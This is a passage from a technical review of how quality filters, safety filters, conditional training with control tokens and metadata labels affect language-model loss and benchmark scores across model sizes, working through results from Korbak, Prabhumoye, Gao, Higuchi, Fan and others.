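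Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, dispute the trend. They trained a classifier to tell a small, high-quality reference collection from ordinary web text, kept the web documents it scored highest, and varied the share kept across several model sizes and training lengths. After allowing for noise in the benchmark scores, they saw no clear relation between compute and the best share to keep. They think Mizrahi and colleagues reached a different conclusion by relying on extrapolation. The two studies also rank documents differently, so the trend may hold for only some filters.

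Benchmark accuracy is an uncertain guide to loss. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, with several of their reference collections, stricter filtering raised accuracy on science questions but made the model worse at predicting the reference collection itself. On some collections, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. Mizrahi and colleagues compared datasets by accuracy rather than training loss, because easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. The share they found best for benchmark questions may not give the lowest loss on retained text.

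### From quality filters to safety filters

Safety filters usually remove far less than the 87% of tokens that RefinedWeb discards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, a filter based on a list of terms removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and a narrower one that added a classifier removed 0.94%. Rathi and Radford's medical classifier flagged more, but still only 18% of documents.

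Under the lost-quantity formula, with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, removing 87% of the tokens without replacement raises the data term of the loss by about 111%. Removing 8.42% raises it by 3.3%, and removing 0.94% raises it by 0.35%, if the removed documents are of average length. A safety filter therefore has a quantity effect some 30 to 300 times smaller, and its developer can replace the missing text much more easily. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the raw pool did better only after the filtered side had run short of text, and removing 1% or even 8% of a large web collection need not cause such a shortage.

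Quality filters also have an advantage that safety filters may lack. They discard text from which a small model learns little per token, so they help at first, and raw text needs much more training to catch up. Mohri and colleagues suggest that text does lasting harm when it is wrong, as when many documents claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They had a language model check web pages that matched exam questions in four subjects. The average number of pages supporting the right answer ranged from 2.0 to 5.9 across subjects, while the average number contradicting it was at most 0.23. Dangerous instructions are often dangerous because they are accurate, so removing them offers no comparable gain. A safety filter might therefore carry a small penalty even in models where a quality filter still helps.

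The argument for a growing penalty is stronger when it is based on the subject of the removed text rather than the amount. A quality filter removes some of the text on many subjects, while a safety filter may remove nearly all the text on one. In the simple model where predictions depend on which words follow in similar training examples, removing every similar example with the right next word reduces that word's probability to zero. Mohri and colleagues mention this danger for filters that discard 99% of the data. A safety filter could create the same danger within a narrow subject while discarding less than 1%.

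Experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues show that the choice of text can affect loss even when there are enough documents to train without repetition. In one test with models of 350 million parameters, they split the reference collection into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one, which most resembled ordinary web text. Fresh text of the favoured kind did not make up for what the filter had removed. The test used a single model size, so it supports the existence of a gap caused by content but doesn't show whether larger models would narrow it.

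The increase in loss from a safety filter would probably be concentrated in subjects close to the excluded one, and averaging over all retained text could make it look negligible. If loss rises by 0.5 nats on a neighbouring subject that makes up 1% of the retained text, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. Under the C^(−0.15) law, closing that gap takes about 3% more compute when the reducible loss is 1.0, and about 18% more when it is 0.2.

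## Whether labelling unwanted text costs anything: conditional training

Conditional training avoids the gap in content that a safety filter may leave, but it has drawbacks. The model uses capacity on unwanted text, the control tokens take up room in the training data, and the developer has to compute the labels.

Korbak and colleagues ran the central experiment. They found that conditional training barely reduced performance on most tests, but they used only one model size, and their closest equivalent to a loss measurement needs some interpretation. Later studies used models of up to 8.3 billion parameters with toxicity labels and up to 12 billion with quality labels, but most did not measure loss.

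### Three tasks and six objectives

Korbak and colleagues gave their 124-million-parameter models the architecture of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. They set three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

- **Toxicity.** The training text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. A classifier called Detoxify gave each sentence a probability of being toxic.
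- **Personal information.** The text again came from the Pile. A tool called Scrubadub counted e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar details in each sentence, along with any name of a person, place or organisation.
- **Python style.** The training text was 1.5 million Python files. A checker counted violations of PEP 8, the standard style guide for Python, on each line.

The reward R of a segment is minus its score, so cleaner text has a higher reward. Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives to a document x, made up of segments x¹ to xⁿ. Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(x), which is the same as minimising the loss. Three of the alternatives are

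- filtering: log π(x) if the document's average reward is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise
- conditional training: log π(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ), where cⁱ is the control token for segment xⁱ
- unlikelihood training: the sum of log π(xⁱ | earlier text) over segments with reward above t, plus α times the sum of log(1 − π(token | earlier text)) over every token in the other segments

Unlikelihood training penalises the model for assigning probability to flagged tokens. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the loss, before multiplying by the weight α, while a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01 nats. The last two objectives come from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), so that cleaner segments count for more. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected reward from R.

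Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each objective. Ordinary pretraining, filtering and conditional training ended up with identical values within each task, so these settings don't explain the differences between the three.

The thresholds were strict. For conditional training, a sentence counted as wanted only if Detoxify estimated its probability of being toxic at below about 0.06%, so the marker for unwanted text probably covered many inoffensive sentences. In the personal-information task, a single detected name was enough to mark a sentence as unwanted. The filter for that task dropped documents with more than about one detected item per 3,500 characters (roughly a page), so little news, history or biography would pass.

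### From KL divergence to loss

To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a far larger model with 175 billion parameters. They drew 4,096 samples of at most 64 tokens from GPT-3 and computed

KL = (1/N) Σ ln [p(xᵢ) / π(xᵢ)]

where N is the number of samples, p(xᵢ) is the probability that GPT-3 gives to sample xᵢ, and π(xᵢ) is the probability that the small model gives to it. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. For the Python task they used samples from Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on code.

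They scored every model on the same samples. The KL values of a conditional model π_c and an ordinary model π_o therefore contain exactly the same terms ln p(xᵢ), which cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

KL_c − KL_o = (1/N) Σ [−ln π_c(xᵢ)] − (1/N) Σ [−ln π_o(xᵢ)]

The right-hand side is the difference between the two models' total prediction errors per sample. Suppose GPT-3 assigns a 60-token sample a log-probability of −150, the ordinary model −240 and the conditional model −243. The sample then adds 90 nats to the ordinary model's KL sum and 93 to the conditional model's. The difference is 3 nats, or 0.05 nats per token, and it doesn't depend on GPT-3's log-probability.

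A KL gap is therefore a loss penalty on text written by GPT-3, measured per sample instead of per token. Samples are at most 64 tokens long, so a KL gap of 1 nat means a loss penalty of at least 0.016 nats per token.

A higher KL value does not by itself show that a model predicts retained text worse, because GPT-3 learned from ordinary web pages and its samples contain some of the text the treated models were meant to avoid. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3. The problem is worst in the personal-information task, where a treated model that has learned to avoid names gives a low probability to every GPT-3 sample that mentions London. This raises its KL value even if its other predictions are as good as before.

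### How the control tokens affect the score

For the KL measurement, Korbak and colleagues placed the marker for wanted text in front of each GPT-3 sample, but the model did not have to predict the marker. In the Python task, they also put the marker between the lines of each Codex sample.

The marker changes the loss even if the model has learned perfectly. Suppose that 95% of sentences are wanted and that a sentence x is certainly one of them. By Bayes' rule,

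π(x | wanted) = π(x) / 0.95

so the marker lowers the loss on x by 0.05 nats, simply because it rules out the other 5% of sentences. Spread over 25 tokens, that is 0.002 nats per token. If x is certainly unwanted, a perfect model gives it a probability of zero after the marker, and the loss is infinite. Real models are less extreme, but scoring everything after the marker for wanted text gives a small advantage on retained text and a potentially large disadvantage on excluded text.

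A second effect comes from missing control tokens. In training, nearly every sentence began with one, but in the toxicity and personal-information tasks each GPT-3 sample had only one, at the start. Korbak and colleagues anticipated this mismatch and left out the control token before a random 1% of training sentences, which slightly improved the KL values.

It may not have removed the mismatch. A model that has learned the 1% rate assigns 99% probability to a control token at the end of a sentence, leaving 1% for continuing directly to the next word. Each sentence after the first then adds −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, to the sample's penalty. A 60-token sample with two such boundaries would show a penalty of about 0.15 nats per token, larger than most of the penalties discussed so far, even if the model predicted ordinary words perfectly. This penalty disappears if the scorer sets the probability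 of the control tokens to zero and rescales the rest. The paper's appendix describes this step for generating text but not for the KL measurement.

Both effects would tend to make conditional training look worse than it is. But Korbak and colleagues chose each method's threshold partly by its KL value, which biases the comparison the other way because ordinary pretraining could not benefit from that choice.

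### Results at 124 million parameters

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's samples by 92%, from 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Among the five alternatives, it had the lowest toxicity and the best KL value. On the other two tasks, no alternative beat it on both measures.

Filtering was best or second-best at reducing unwanted text, but it had the largest KL penalty of any method in the personal-information and Python tasks. That penalty reflects both the repetition of the remaining text and the loss of the removed content, and some of it comes from GPT-3 and Codex samples of the kind the filter was meant to exclude. Labelling did better than this form of filtering, but the result is weak evidence about filters that remove a few per cent of a large collection.

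Benchmark results for conditional training were similar. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than ordinary pretraining in both text tasks. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, each model was trained further on each test's own examples, and its scores were then averaged over eight tests.

| Objective | GLUE average, toxicity task | GLUE average, personal-information task |
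|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The gap between conditional and ordinary training is −0.7 points on one task and +0.4 on the other, and the standard deviations are 0.6 to 0.9. Those standard deviations reflect only variation across three repeats of the further training. Each model was pretrained only once, so the true uncertainty is greater.

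These GLUE scores are a poor substitute for loss. In the personal-information task, filtering had the worst KL value but lost only 0.7 points on GLUE. Advantage-weighted regression also did badly on KL, yet it scored higher on GLUE than ordinary pretraining. A randomly initialised model with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the whole benefit of pretraining on 3.32 billion tokens is about 19 points. An increase in loss of a few hundredths of a nat could easily go unnoticed in these scores.

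Only HumanEval, where a model writes short Python programs and automatic tests check them, showed a clear loss in performance. All the alternatives did worse than ordinary pretraining, except that filtering caught up when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods. Labelling code could itself have made the model worse at programming, but the test also put conditional training at a disadvantage. The model had learned to write a control token before almost every line, and Korbak and colleagues blocked those tokens after the first, so it had to write whole programs in a format it had rarely seen.

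All of these results come from one model size. Korbak and colleagues plot KL and toxicity throughout training, and with conditional training the toxicity score was still falling at the end. But those curves cover only one run of 3.32 billion tokens, so they can't test the spare-capacity argument.

Part of the penalty should shrink as training runs get longer. If a sentence has 25 tokens on average, its control token takes up about 4% of the sequence. If the total number of training tokens is fixed, the model therefore trains on about 4% less text. The lost-quantity formula, with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, gives a penalty of 0.010 nats for 3.3 billion tokens and 0.001 nats for 1 trillion. The model also needs some training to learn what the control tokens mean. When Korbak and colleagues added control tokens to an already pretrained model, its KL value got noticeably worse for the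 first 100 million tokens. That delay is 3% of their run, but would be 0.01% of a 1-trillion-token run.

### Toxicity labels in models of up to 8.3 billion parameters

Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, it got good results with the tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open collection of training text, notes that Google's report gives too little detail to reproduce the method. Neither account mentions a comparison between PaLM 2's loss and that of a model trained without labels, so PaLM 2 shows that the method is practical in a large model but not how labelling affects loss.

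Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) ran a more informative test in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They trained models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on text cut into 2,000-token samples, and scored each sample with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They compared ordinary pretraining with three treatments.

Their instruction method puts a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before 90% of the samples that score below 0.1, and a matching sentence before 90% of those that score 0.5 or more. About 31% of all samples get the first label, 4% get the second and 65% get none. Their score method adds a short tag such as "toxicity: 0.1" in the same way but labels fewer of the clean samples. The filter replaces the 4.14% of samples that score 0.5 or more with cleaner ones.

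The comparison is fair in two respects that were uncertain in the earlier experiment. First, labels displace no text, because each training sequence has 2,048 positions and the text fills only 2,000. The ordinary model gets padding in the other 48. Second, Prabhumoye and colleagues ran the benchmarks without labels, and the treated models can handle unlabelled text normally because most of their training samples carry no label.

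The table shows average percentage accuracy on five benchmarks. A run of 96 million samples is about 190 billion tokens, and one of 150 million is about 300 billion.

| Parameters | Samples | Ordinary | Instruction labels | Score labels | Filter with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 96 million | 47.5 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| 357 million | 150 million | 48.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
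| 1.3 billion | 96 million | 52.6 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 150 million | 54.4 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| 8.3 billion | 150 million | 64.9 | 65.3 | not trained | 64.8 |

The instruction method gained 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 points in the first three rows, lost 0.7 in the fourth and gained 0.4 in the last, with no trend by size. The fourth row looks like a penalty, and two further variants of the method, which labelled fewer clean samples, also fell short of the ordinary model there. But all the labelled variants were ahead at the same model size with less training. Every treatment in a row is compared with the same ordinary model, so if that model scored well by chance, they would all look worse.

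The filter's advantage changes more smoothly, falling from 0.5 points in the smallest run to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, then becoming a deficit of 0.1 in the largest. This is the direction expected from the quality-filter experiments, but the differences are smaller than the swings in the instruction column, and a second set of runs could easily change the order.

The benefit of labelling grew slightly with model size. When the instruction for non-toxic text preceded each prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by 60% at 357 million parameters, 64% at 1.3 billion and 70% at 8.3 billion, after 150 million samples. The filter reduced it by 16% to 20%. Larger models seem to separate toxic from non-toxic text better when a label specifies which to write.

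Prabhumoye and colleagues report only one figure for loss. At 357 million parameters and 150 million samples, the instruction method raised perplexity by 0.85%, a loss penalty of 0.0085 nats, though the same model scored 0.9% higher than the ordinary one on the benchmarks. Under the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, an ordinary model of the same size would reach the same loss with about 16% fewer tokens, and one trained on the same tokens would reach it with 5% fewer parameters. The token saving is large because the model was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter, and further training would have improved it only slowly.

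If unwanted text and labels took up the same 5% of parameters at every model size, the penalty would fall to about 0.003 nats at 8.3 billion parameters. If they took up a fixed number of parameters, the penalty would fall much faster. Measuring the 8.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity could have tested both predictions, and would have been far more sensitive than averaging five benchmarks, since that average moves by half a point for no clear reason.

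### Richer labels in later work

No published repeat of Korbak and colleagues' experiment appears to report loss at several model sizes. Two projects from 2026 extend the idea to labels that carry more information than "wanted" or "unwanted", and they show how this might change labelling's effect on language modelling.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, label each stretch of about 256 tokens with features from a set of 844, such as topic or tone. A separate encoder processes the features and passes them to the part of the network that predicts text. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.317 on a combined set of benchmarks, compared with 0.338 for Pythia, a public 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on similar conversations.

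Castillo and colleagues attribute the drop to repetition, since the model processed 500 billion tokens by making more than nine passes over 54 billion. Repetition may not be the whole explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula treats those passes as equivalent to about 400 billion fresh tokens, more than the 300 billion that Pythia processed, although the later work on repetition would give a lower figure. The two models also trained on different text. Castillo and colleagues spliced their documents together from pieces to make the model rely on the features, and the encoder takes up parameters. In a smaller version of the model, removing the encoder and its connections would reduce the parameter count from 412 million to 286 million. The benchmark gap therefore doesn't show how much labelling itself lowers performance.

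They also prove that a correct label at test time reduces the lowest possible loss on a stretch of text by the amount of information the label adds to the earlier text. Castillo and colleagues want that amount to be large, because a large amount teaches the model to depend on the features. A two-way label adds only a small amount. If 5% of sentences are unwanted, the label contains at most 0.2 nats per sentence, or 0.008 nats per token at 25 tokens per sentence. But that is about as large as the one penalty that Prabhumoye and colleagues measured.

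Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, label documents by quality instead of harm. A language model rates each document on a five-step scale, and the rating goes in front of the text. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on roughly 100 billion tokens, labelling only the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 on benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary pretraining.

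In a more relevant test, they continued training a partly trained 7.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics or code. When tested without a label, the model trained with labels scored close to the ordinary model, so learning to use the labels did not visibly lower its scores at this size. It did better when given the high-quality label. This comparison again uses benchmarks. Quality labels may also hurt performance less than harm labels do, because they sort text that the model has to learn anyway.

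Producing the labels takes compute. By the usual approximation, which Cui and colleagues use, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, while running a finished model takes 2. Detoxify is built on a network of 124 million parameters, so labelling the text once would take a third as much compute as training a model of the same size, but only 0.06% as much as training a model of 70 billion. Richer labels take more compute. Castillo and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to extract their features, and estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half the compute of the pretraining run. Labelling compute shrinks relative to training compute as models grow only if the developer doesn't also use a larger model to write the labels.

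## Whether labelling stays free in larger models: metadata conditioning

Few studies have measured how harm labels affect loss in larger models. Experiments with metadata conditioning partly fill this gap. The method works like Korbak and colleagues' conditional training, and researchers have tried it in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. However, its labels describe a document's source or topic, not whether the document is harmful.

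This difference affects how far the results carry over to harm labels. Metadata experiments retain all their text, so excluded text in the test set can't distort the loss. But a general-purpose model has to write like both an encyclopedia and a cookery blog, and labels that distinguish the two may help it learn both. A harm label mostly marks text that the model should never produce, so it may help less. One label per document also takes up less of the training sequence than a control token before nearly every sentence. Metadata is therefore probably a favourable case for labelling, so a penalty here would be a warning about harm labels, but finding no penalty would be only mildly reassuring.

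### How much a label lowers the loss by itself

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount that a label saves by itself. If p(x) is the true probability of a text x, and p(x | c) its probability given the label c, then

ln p(x | c) − ln p(x) = ln p(c | x) − ln p(c)

The left-hand side is the number of nats that a perfect predictor saves on x by seeing the label first. Averaging over all texts and their labels gives the mutual information between text and label:

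I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X)

H(C) is the entropy of the label, the average of −ln p(c), which measures how hard the label is to guess before reading the text. H(C | X) measures how hard it is to guess after reading the whole text. The saving can't exceed H(C), and it equals H(C) only when the text completely determines the label.

A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so it can lower the average loss on a 20-token sentence by at most 0.035 nats per token. A model trained with labels could therefore be 0.02 nats per token worse than an unlabelled model on text without labels, yet look 0.015 nats per token better when tested with them. The effect is smaller for long documents because each label covers more tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, the same label lowers the loss by at most 0.0007 nats per token.

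This distortion grows with scale when measured in compute. The most that labels can reduce the loss depends only on the text and its labels, so matching that reduction takes more and more compute as the reducible loss shrinks. A researcher who always supplied the labels at test time could conclude that labelling gets more valuable with scale, even if it taught the models nothing. Only a comparison without labels at test time can show whether labelling carries a penalty.

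### Web addresses at four model sizes

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called "metadata conditioning then cooldown" (MeCo). For the first 90% of training, each document follows a header giving its website's domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document, because training on the header tokens slightly lowered benchmark scores in early trials. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without headers, and the learning rate continues on the same schedule.

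A model trained with headers needs some label-free text to perform well without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model that had headers throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. With a label-free phase, it averaged 56.7%. Because 16 billion tokens, a tenth of the run, were enough to recover more than six points, most of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar format rather than missing knowledge. Spreading the plain documents evenly through the run worked almost as well, at 56.4%.

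Gao and colleagues report perplexity only at this size. It was 13.2 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for MeCo, a loss penalty of about 0.008 nats. Because they round perplexity to one decimal place, the true penalty could be anywhere from zero to 0.015 nats. They don't say whether the validation documents had headers, but it seems more likely that they didn't, since the finished model is meant to work on plain text.

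If the headers were present, the true penalty could be larger than the measured one. Wikipedia, the most common site in the training data, supplies 0.256% of the documents, so its name carries about 6 nats of information. The name of a site that supplies one document in 100,000 carries 11.5 nats. For documents of 1,000 tokens, headers like these could hide up to about 0.01 nats per token of the penalty.

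MeCo did better on benchmarks but worse on perplexity than ordinary training on the same number of tokens. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7%, compared with 160 billion tokens for MeCo, so on benchmarks the headers helped as much as 80 billion extra tokens. But that model's perplexity was 12.9, clearly better than MeCo's. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, MeCo's penalty of 0.008 nats means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with about 18 billion fewer tokens than MeCo used. Gao and colleagues conclude that perplexity is not always a reliable guide to benchmark performance.

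If labels take up the same share of parameters at every size, the penalty that Prabhumoye and colleagues measured for toxicity labels would fall to about 0.005 nats at 1.6 billion parameters. The rounded MeCo figure is compatible with this, but also with a penalty that stays the same or nearly doubles. The two experiments also differ in their labels, text and training length.

At the other sizes there are only benchmark scores, averaged over the same ten tasks.

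| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Ordinary | MeCo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 267 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 100 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 53 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 10 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |

Gao and colleagues think models above a billion parameters gain more, but call the trend noisy. The 8-billion-parameter model is hard to compare with the rest. They trained it on half as many tokens, tripled its weight decay, and cut its learning rate to a sixth of the usual value because training was unstable. Its label-free phase was also slightly longer, at 12.5% of the run.

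The largest model's shorter training run may matter most. Its gain of 0.6 points after 80 billion tokens was twice the 1.6-billion-parameter model's gain at that point (0.3), but less than the smaller model's final gain after 160 billion tokens (1.0). It is unclear which comparison is fairer, because the smaller model was only halfway through its learning-rate schedule at 80 billion tokens.

Chance could also explain much of the variation. Gao and colleagues trained each model once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter run with three different sets of documents, and the average scores ranged only from 55.5% to 55.7%. This misses any variation from the first 90% of training. With about 1,000 questions per task, the choice of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about half a point, although some of that error cancels in the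 comparison because both models are tested on the same questions. One task, OpenBookQA, accounts for half the gain at 1.6 billion parameters.

HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most likely ending for a short passage, is arguably the closest of the ten tasks to ordinary text prediction. From the smallest of the four models to the largest, MeCo changed the HellaSwag score by −2.2, +0.6, −0.5 and −1.6 points. These changes show no trend with size, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the three declines could reflect a small penalty or noise.

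The benchmarks therefore show no sign that labelling becomes more harmful between 600 million and 8 billion parameters, and no reliable sign that it becomes more useful. Measuring label-free loss at all four sizes would be a much better test. Gao and colleagues have released models, data and code, so another group might be able to measure it without training new models.

Another experiment bears more directly on harm labels. When each domain name was replaced with a random string, the same one for every page from a site, the average stayed at 56.7%. The labels seem to need only to show which documents belong together. A control token for unwanted text is also an arbitrary string that groups texts, so it could help in the same way. But it divides texts much more coarsely, and coarse labels helped less. With only the last part of the domain name, such as "org", the average was 56.2%, about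 half a point above ordinary pretraining.

### Label-free loss on artificial languages

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) compared label-free loss under much tighter control. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars, so they knew exactly what each label revealed.

Each string begins as a single symbol and goes through five rounds of expansion. In every round, a rule replaces each symbol with two or three new ones. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and a coin toss decides which set applies to the whole string. Five tosses give 32 possible grammars. Three models train with labels that list the outcome of the first toss, the first three tosses or all five, and a fourth model trains without labels.

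In the labelled training sets, half of the strings had labels and half had blank tokens instead. Higuchi and colleagues also put blank tokens before the strings in the unlabelled model's training set, so that every sequence had the same format. They computed the loss only on the string and its end marker.

The four models had almost identical losses when tested without labels. At five positions from the start of the string to about the fiftieth token, their losses never differed by more than 0.0005 nats, far less than any penalty measured in real text. The labelled models had seen only half as many plain strings as the unlabelled one, yet predicted them equally well. Either they learned nearly as much from the labelled strings, or half of the plain strings would have been enough.

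The loss was clearly lower with labels at test time, as the mutual-information identity implies. Five coin tosses contain at most 3.5 nats of information, or 0.035 nats per token over a 100-token string.

Models with equal loss still behaved differently. Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a string and checked whether the model could finish the string without breaking the grammar. The table shows the percentage of valid strings, again without labels.

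| Coin tosses revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| First one | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| First three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely after five tokens, but mostly caught up by ten. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the coin tosses from each model's internal activity. For the models trained with three or five tosses, the classifiers did little better than chance on the first five tokens. After 50 to 100 tokens, most of the difference from the unlabelled model had disappeared.

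They explain this by splitting the prediction into two steps. With x for the prompt, y for its continuation and j for the label,

p(y | x) = Σ p(j | x) · p(y | x, j)

where the sum runs over all possible labels. A model without a label has to infer j from the prompt and then predict y given j. Labelled training makes the second step easier to learn, but gives less practice at the first. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the two effects cancel in the average loss.

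It would be surprising if they cancelled to within 0.0005 nats at every position tested. The failures are also puzzling, because a model that sampled its continuations from its own predictions and nearly always broke the grammar would be assigning valid strings almost no probability, and its loss on them would be visibly higher.

The results for the one-token prompts suggest an explanation. With one toss revealed in training, accuracy after these prompts was 20%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. This suggests the models always picked the most likely next token instead of sampling at random. Doing so can lead to strings that are rare in the test data, where poor predictions hardly affect the average loss. If that happened here, the labelled models were as good as the unlabelled one on typical strings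 and worse only in unusual contexts.

This is the strongest evidence that labelling can avoid a loss penalty, but the strings are far simpler than language, so even a small model may have had capacity to spare. The study also used only one model size, so it can't show whether the penalty changes with scale. It does show that a model can have no measurable loss penalty and still do badly on a task with a short prompt.

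### Copying from the web address

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label on real text: the full web address, an educational-quality score, and a pair of categories for topic and format. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and labelled 90% of the documents, mixing in the unlabelled ones throughout.

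Only the web address lowered perplexity during training, which Fan and colleagues take as evidence that addresses speed up training and the other labels do not. But they measured perplexity with the labels in place, and the identity predicts much of the difference. The quality score has three values in this collection, so it contains at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. The topic and format label has 576 possible combinations, so it contains at most 6.4 nats. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, the quality score could save at most about 0.001 nats per token, and the topic and format label about 0.006, which is too little to see on a plot of training perplexity.

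A full web address can contain much more, because it often includes the page's title. Suppose an address includes ten words from the text and lowers the loss on the first appearance of each by 4 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that lowers the average loss by 0.04 nats per token and perplexity by about 4%, even if the model has learned nothing more about language.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used the same set-up in *Beyond URLs* to test which part of the address lowers the loss. The training loss fell almost as fast with only the part after the domain name, which often summarises the page, as with the full address. They attribute the faster fall to the model copying words from the address. On nine benchmarks, however, this version averaged 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary pretraining, 47.2% for the domain name alone and 47.7% for the full address. Most of the improvement in training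 loss therefore brought little benefit on the benchmarks.

MeCo's headers contain only the domain name, and random strings worked as well as real names, so copying can't explain its benchmark gains. But the gains may depend on how the models were tested. Gao and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, which makes the prompt long. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues tested every model with five examples and with none, always without labels.

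| Labels in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty markers | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Web address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| All of these labels | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

The web address raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt included five examples, but by only 0.2 when it included none. This fits the grammar study, where labelled models needed a longer prompt to do well. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because of differences in training data, models and testing software.

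Labelling may carry a small penalty in the column without examples. Six of the seven labelled models scored 0.4 to 0.9 points below ordinary pretraining. The two models without information in their labels both scored 46.7%, which makes it less likely that the baseline was unusually high by chance. Still, these are single training runs at one model size.

The evidence from *Beyond URLs* is more favourable. Placing either two-digit quality scores or free-form topic labels before the text raised the average to 47.3%, with five examples in the prompt. Five new tokens that were the same for every document still gave 47.1%. These tokens carry no information about the text, so their gain has some other source or is noise. Fan and colleagues averaged the successful methods over three runs but appear to have trained the ordinary model only once, so a difference of 0.4 points may mean little.

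They also placed labels after the text and trained the model to predict them. A label in that position can't help the model predict the text before it, so the loss on the text can be compared directly with an ordinary model's. This is the closest the two web-address studies come to a label-free loss comparison. Among the methods that improved benchmark scores, only placing the web address before the text visibly changed the training loss.

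The models with labels at the end must have used some capacity to predict them, and the one trained on two-digit quality scores predicted those very accurately. At 1.5 billion parameters, using that capacity had no obvious effect on ordinary prediction, though a difference of 0.01 nats would be hard to see on such a plot. The test also covers only the capacity needed to recognise a label, whereas conditional training also requires the model to adjust its predictions to the label.

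### Labels in a 196-billion-parameter model

The Chinese company StepFun trained a much larger model, Step 3.5 Flash, with metadata. The model has 196 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion for each token, and it trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. According to the paper *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each training example began with a readable label giving its type, language, subject area and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict the label as well as the text. After that, the label stayed in the input but no longer counted towards the loss.

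StepFun cites earlier work for the claim that metadata makes the next token easier to predict, which follows from the identity for any informative label. It reports no comparison between models trained with and without labels. Its controlled architecture tests concern the attention mechanism, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. We can't infer the effect of labels from the model's benchmark scores, because the model differs from its competitors in architecture, data and training method.

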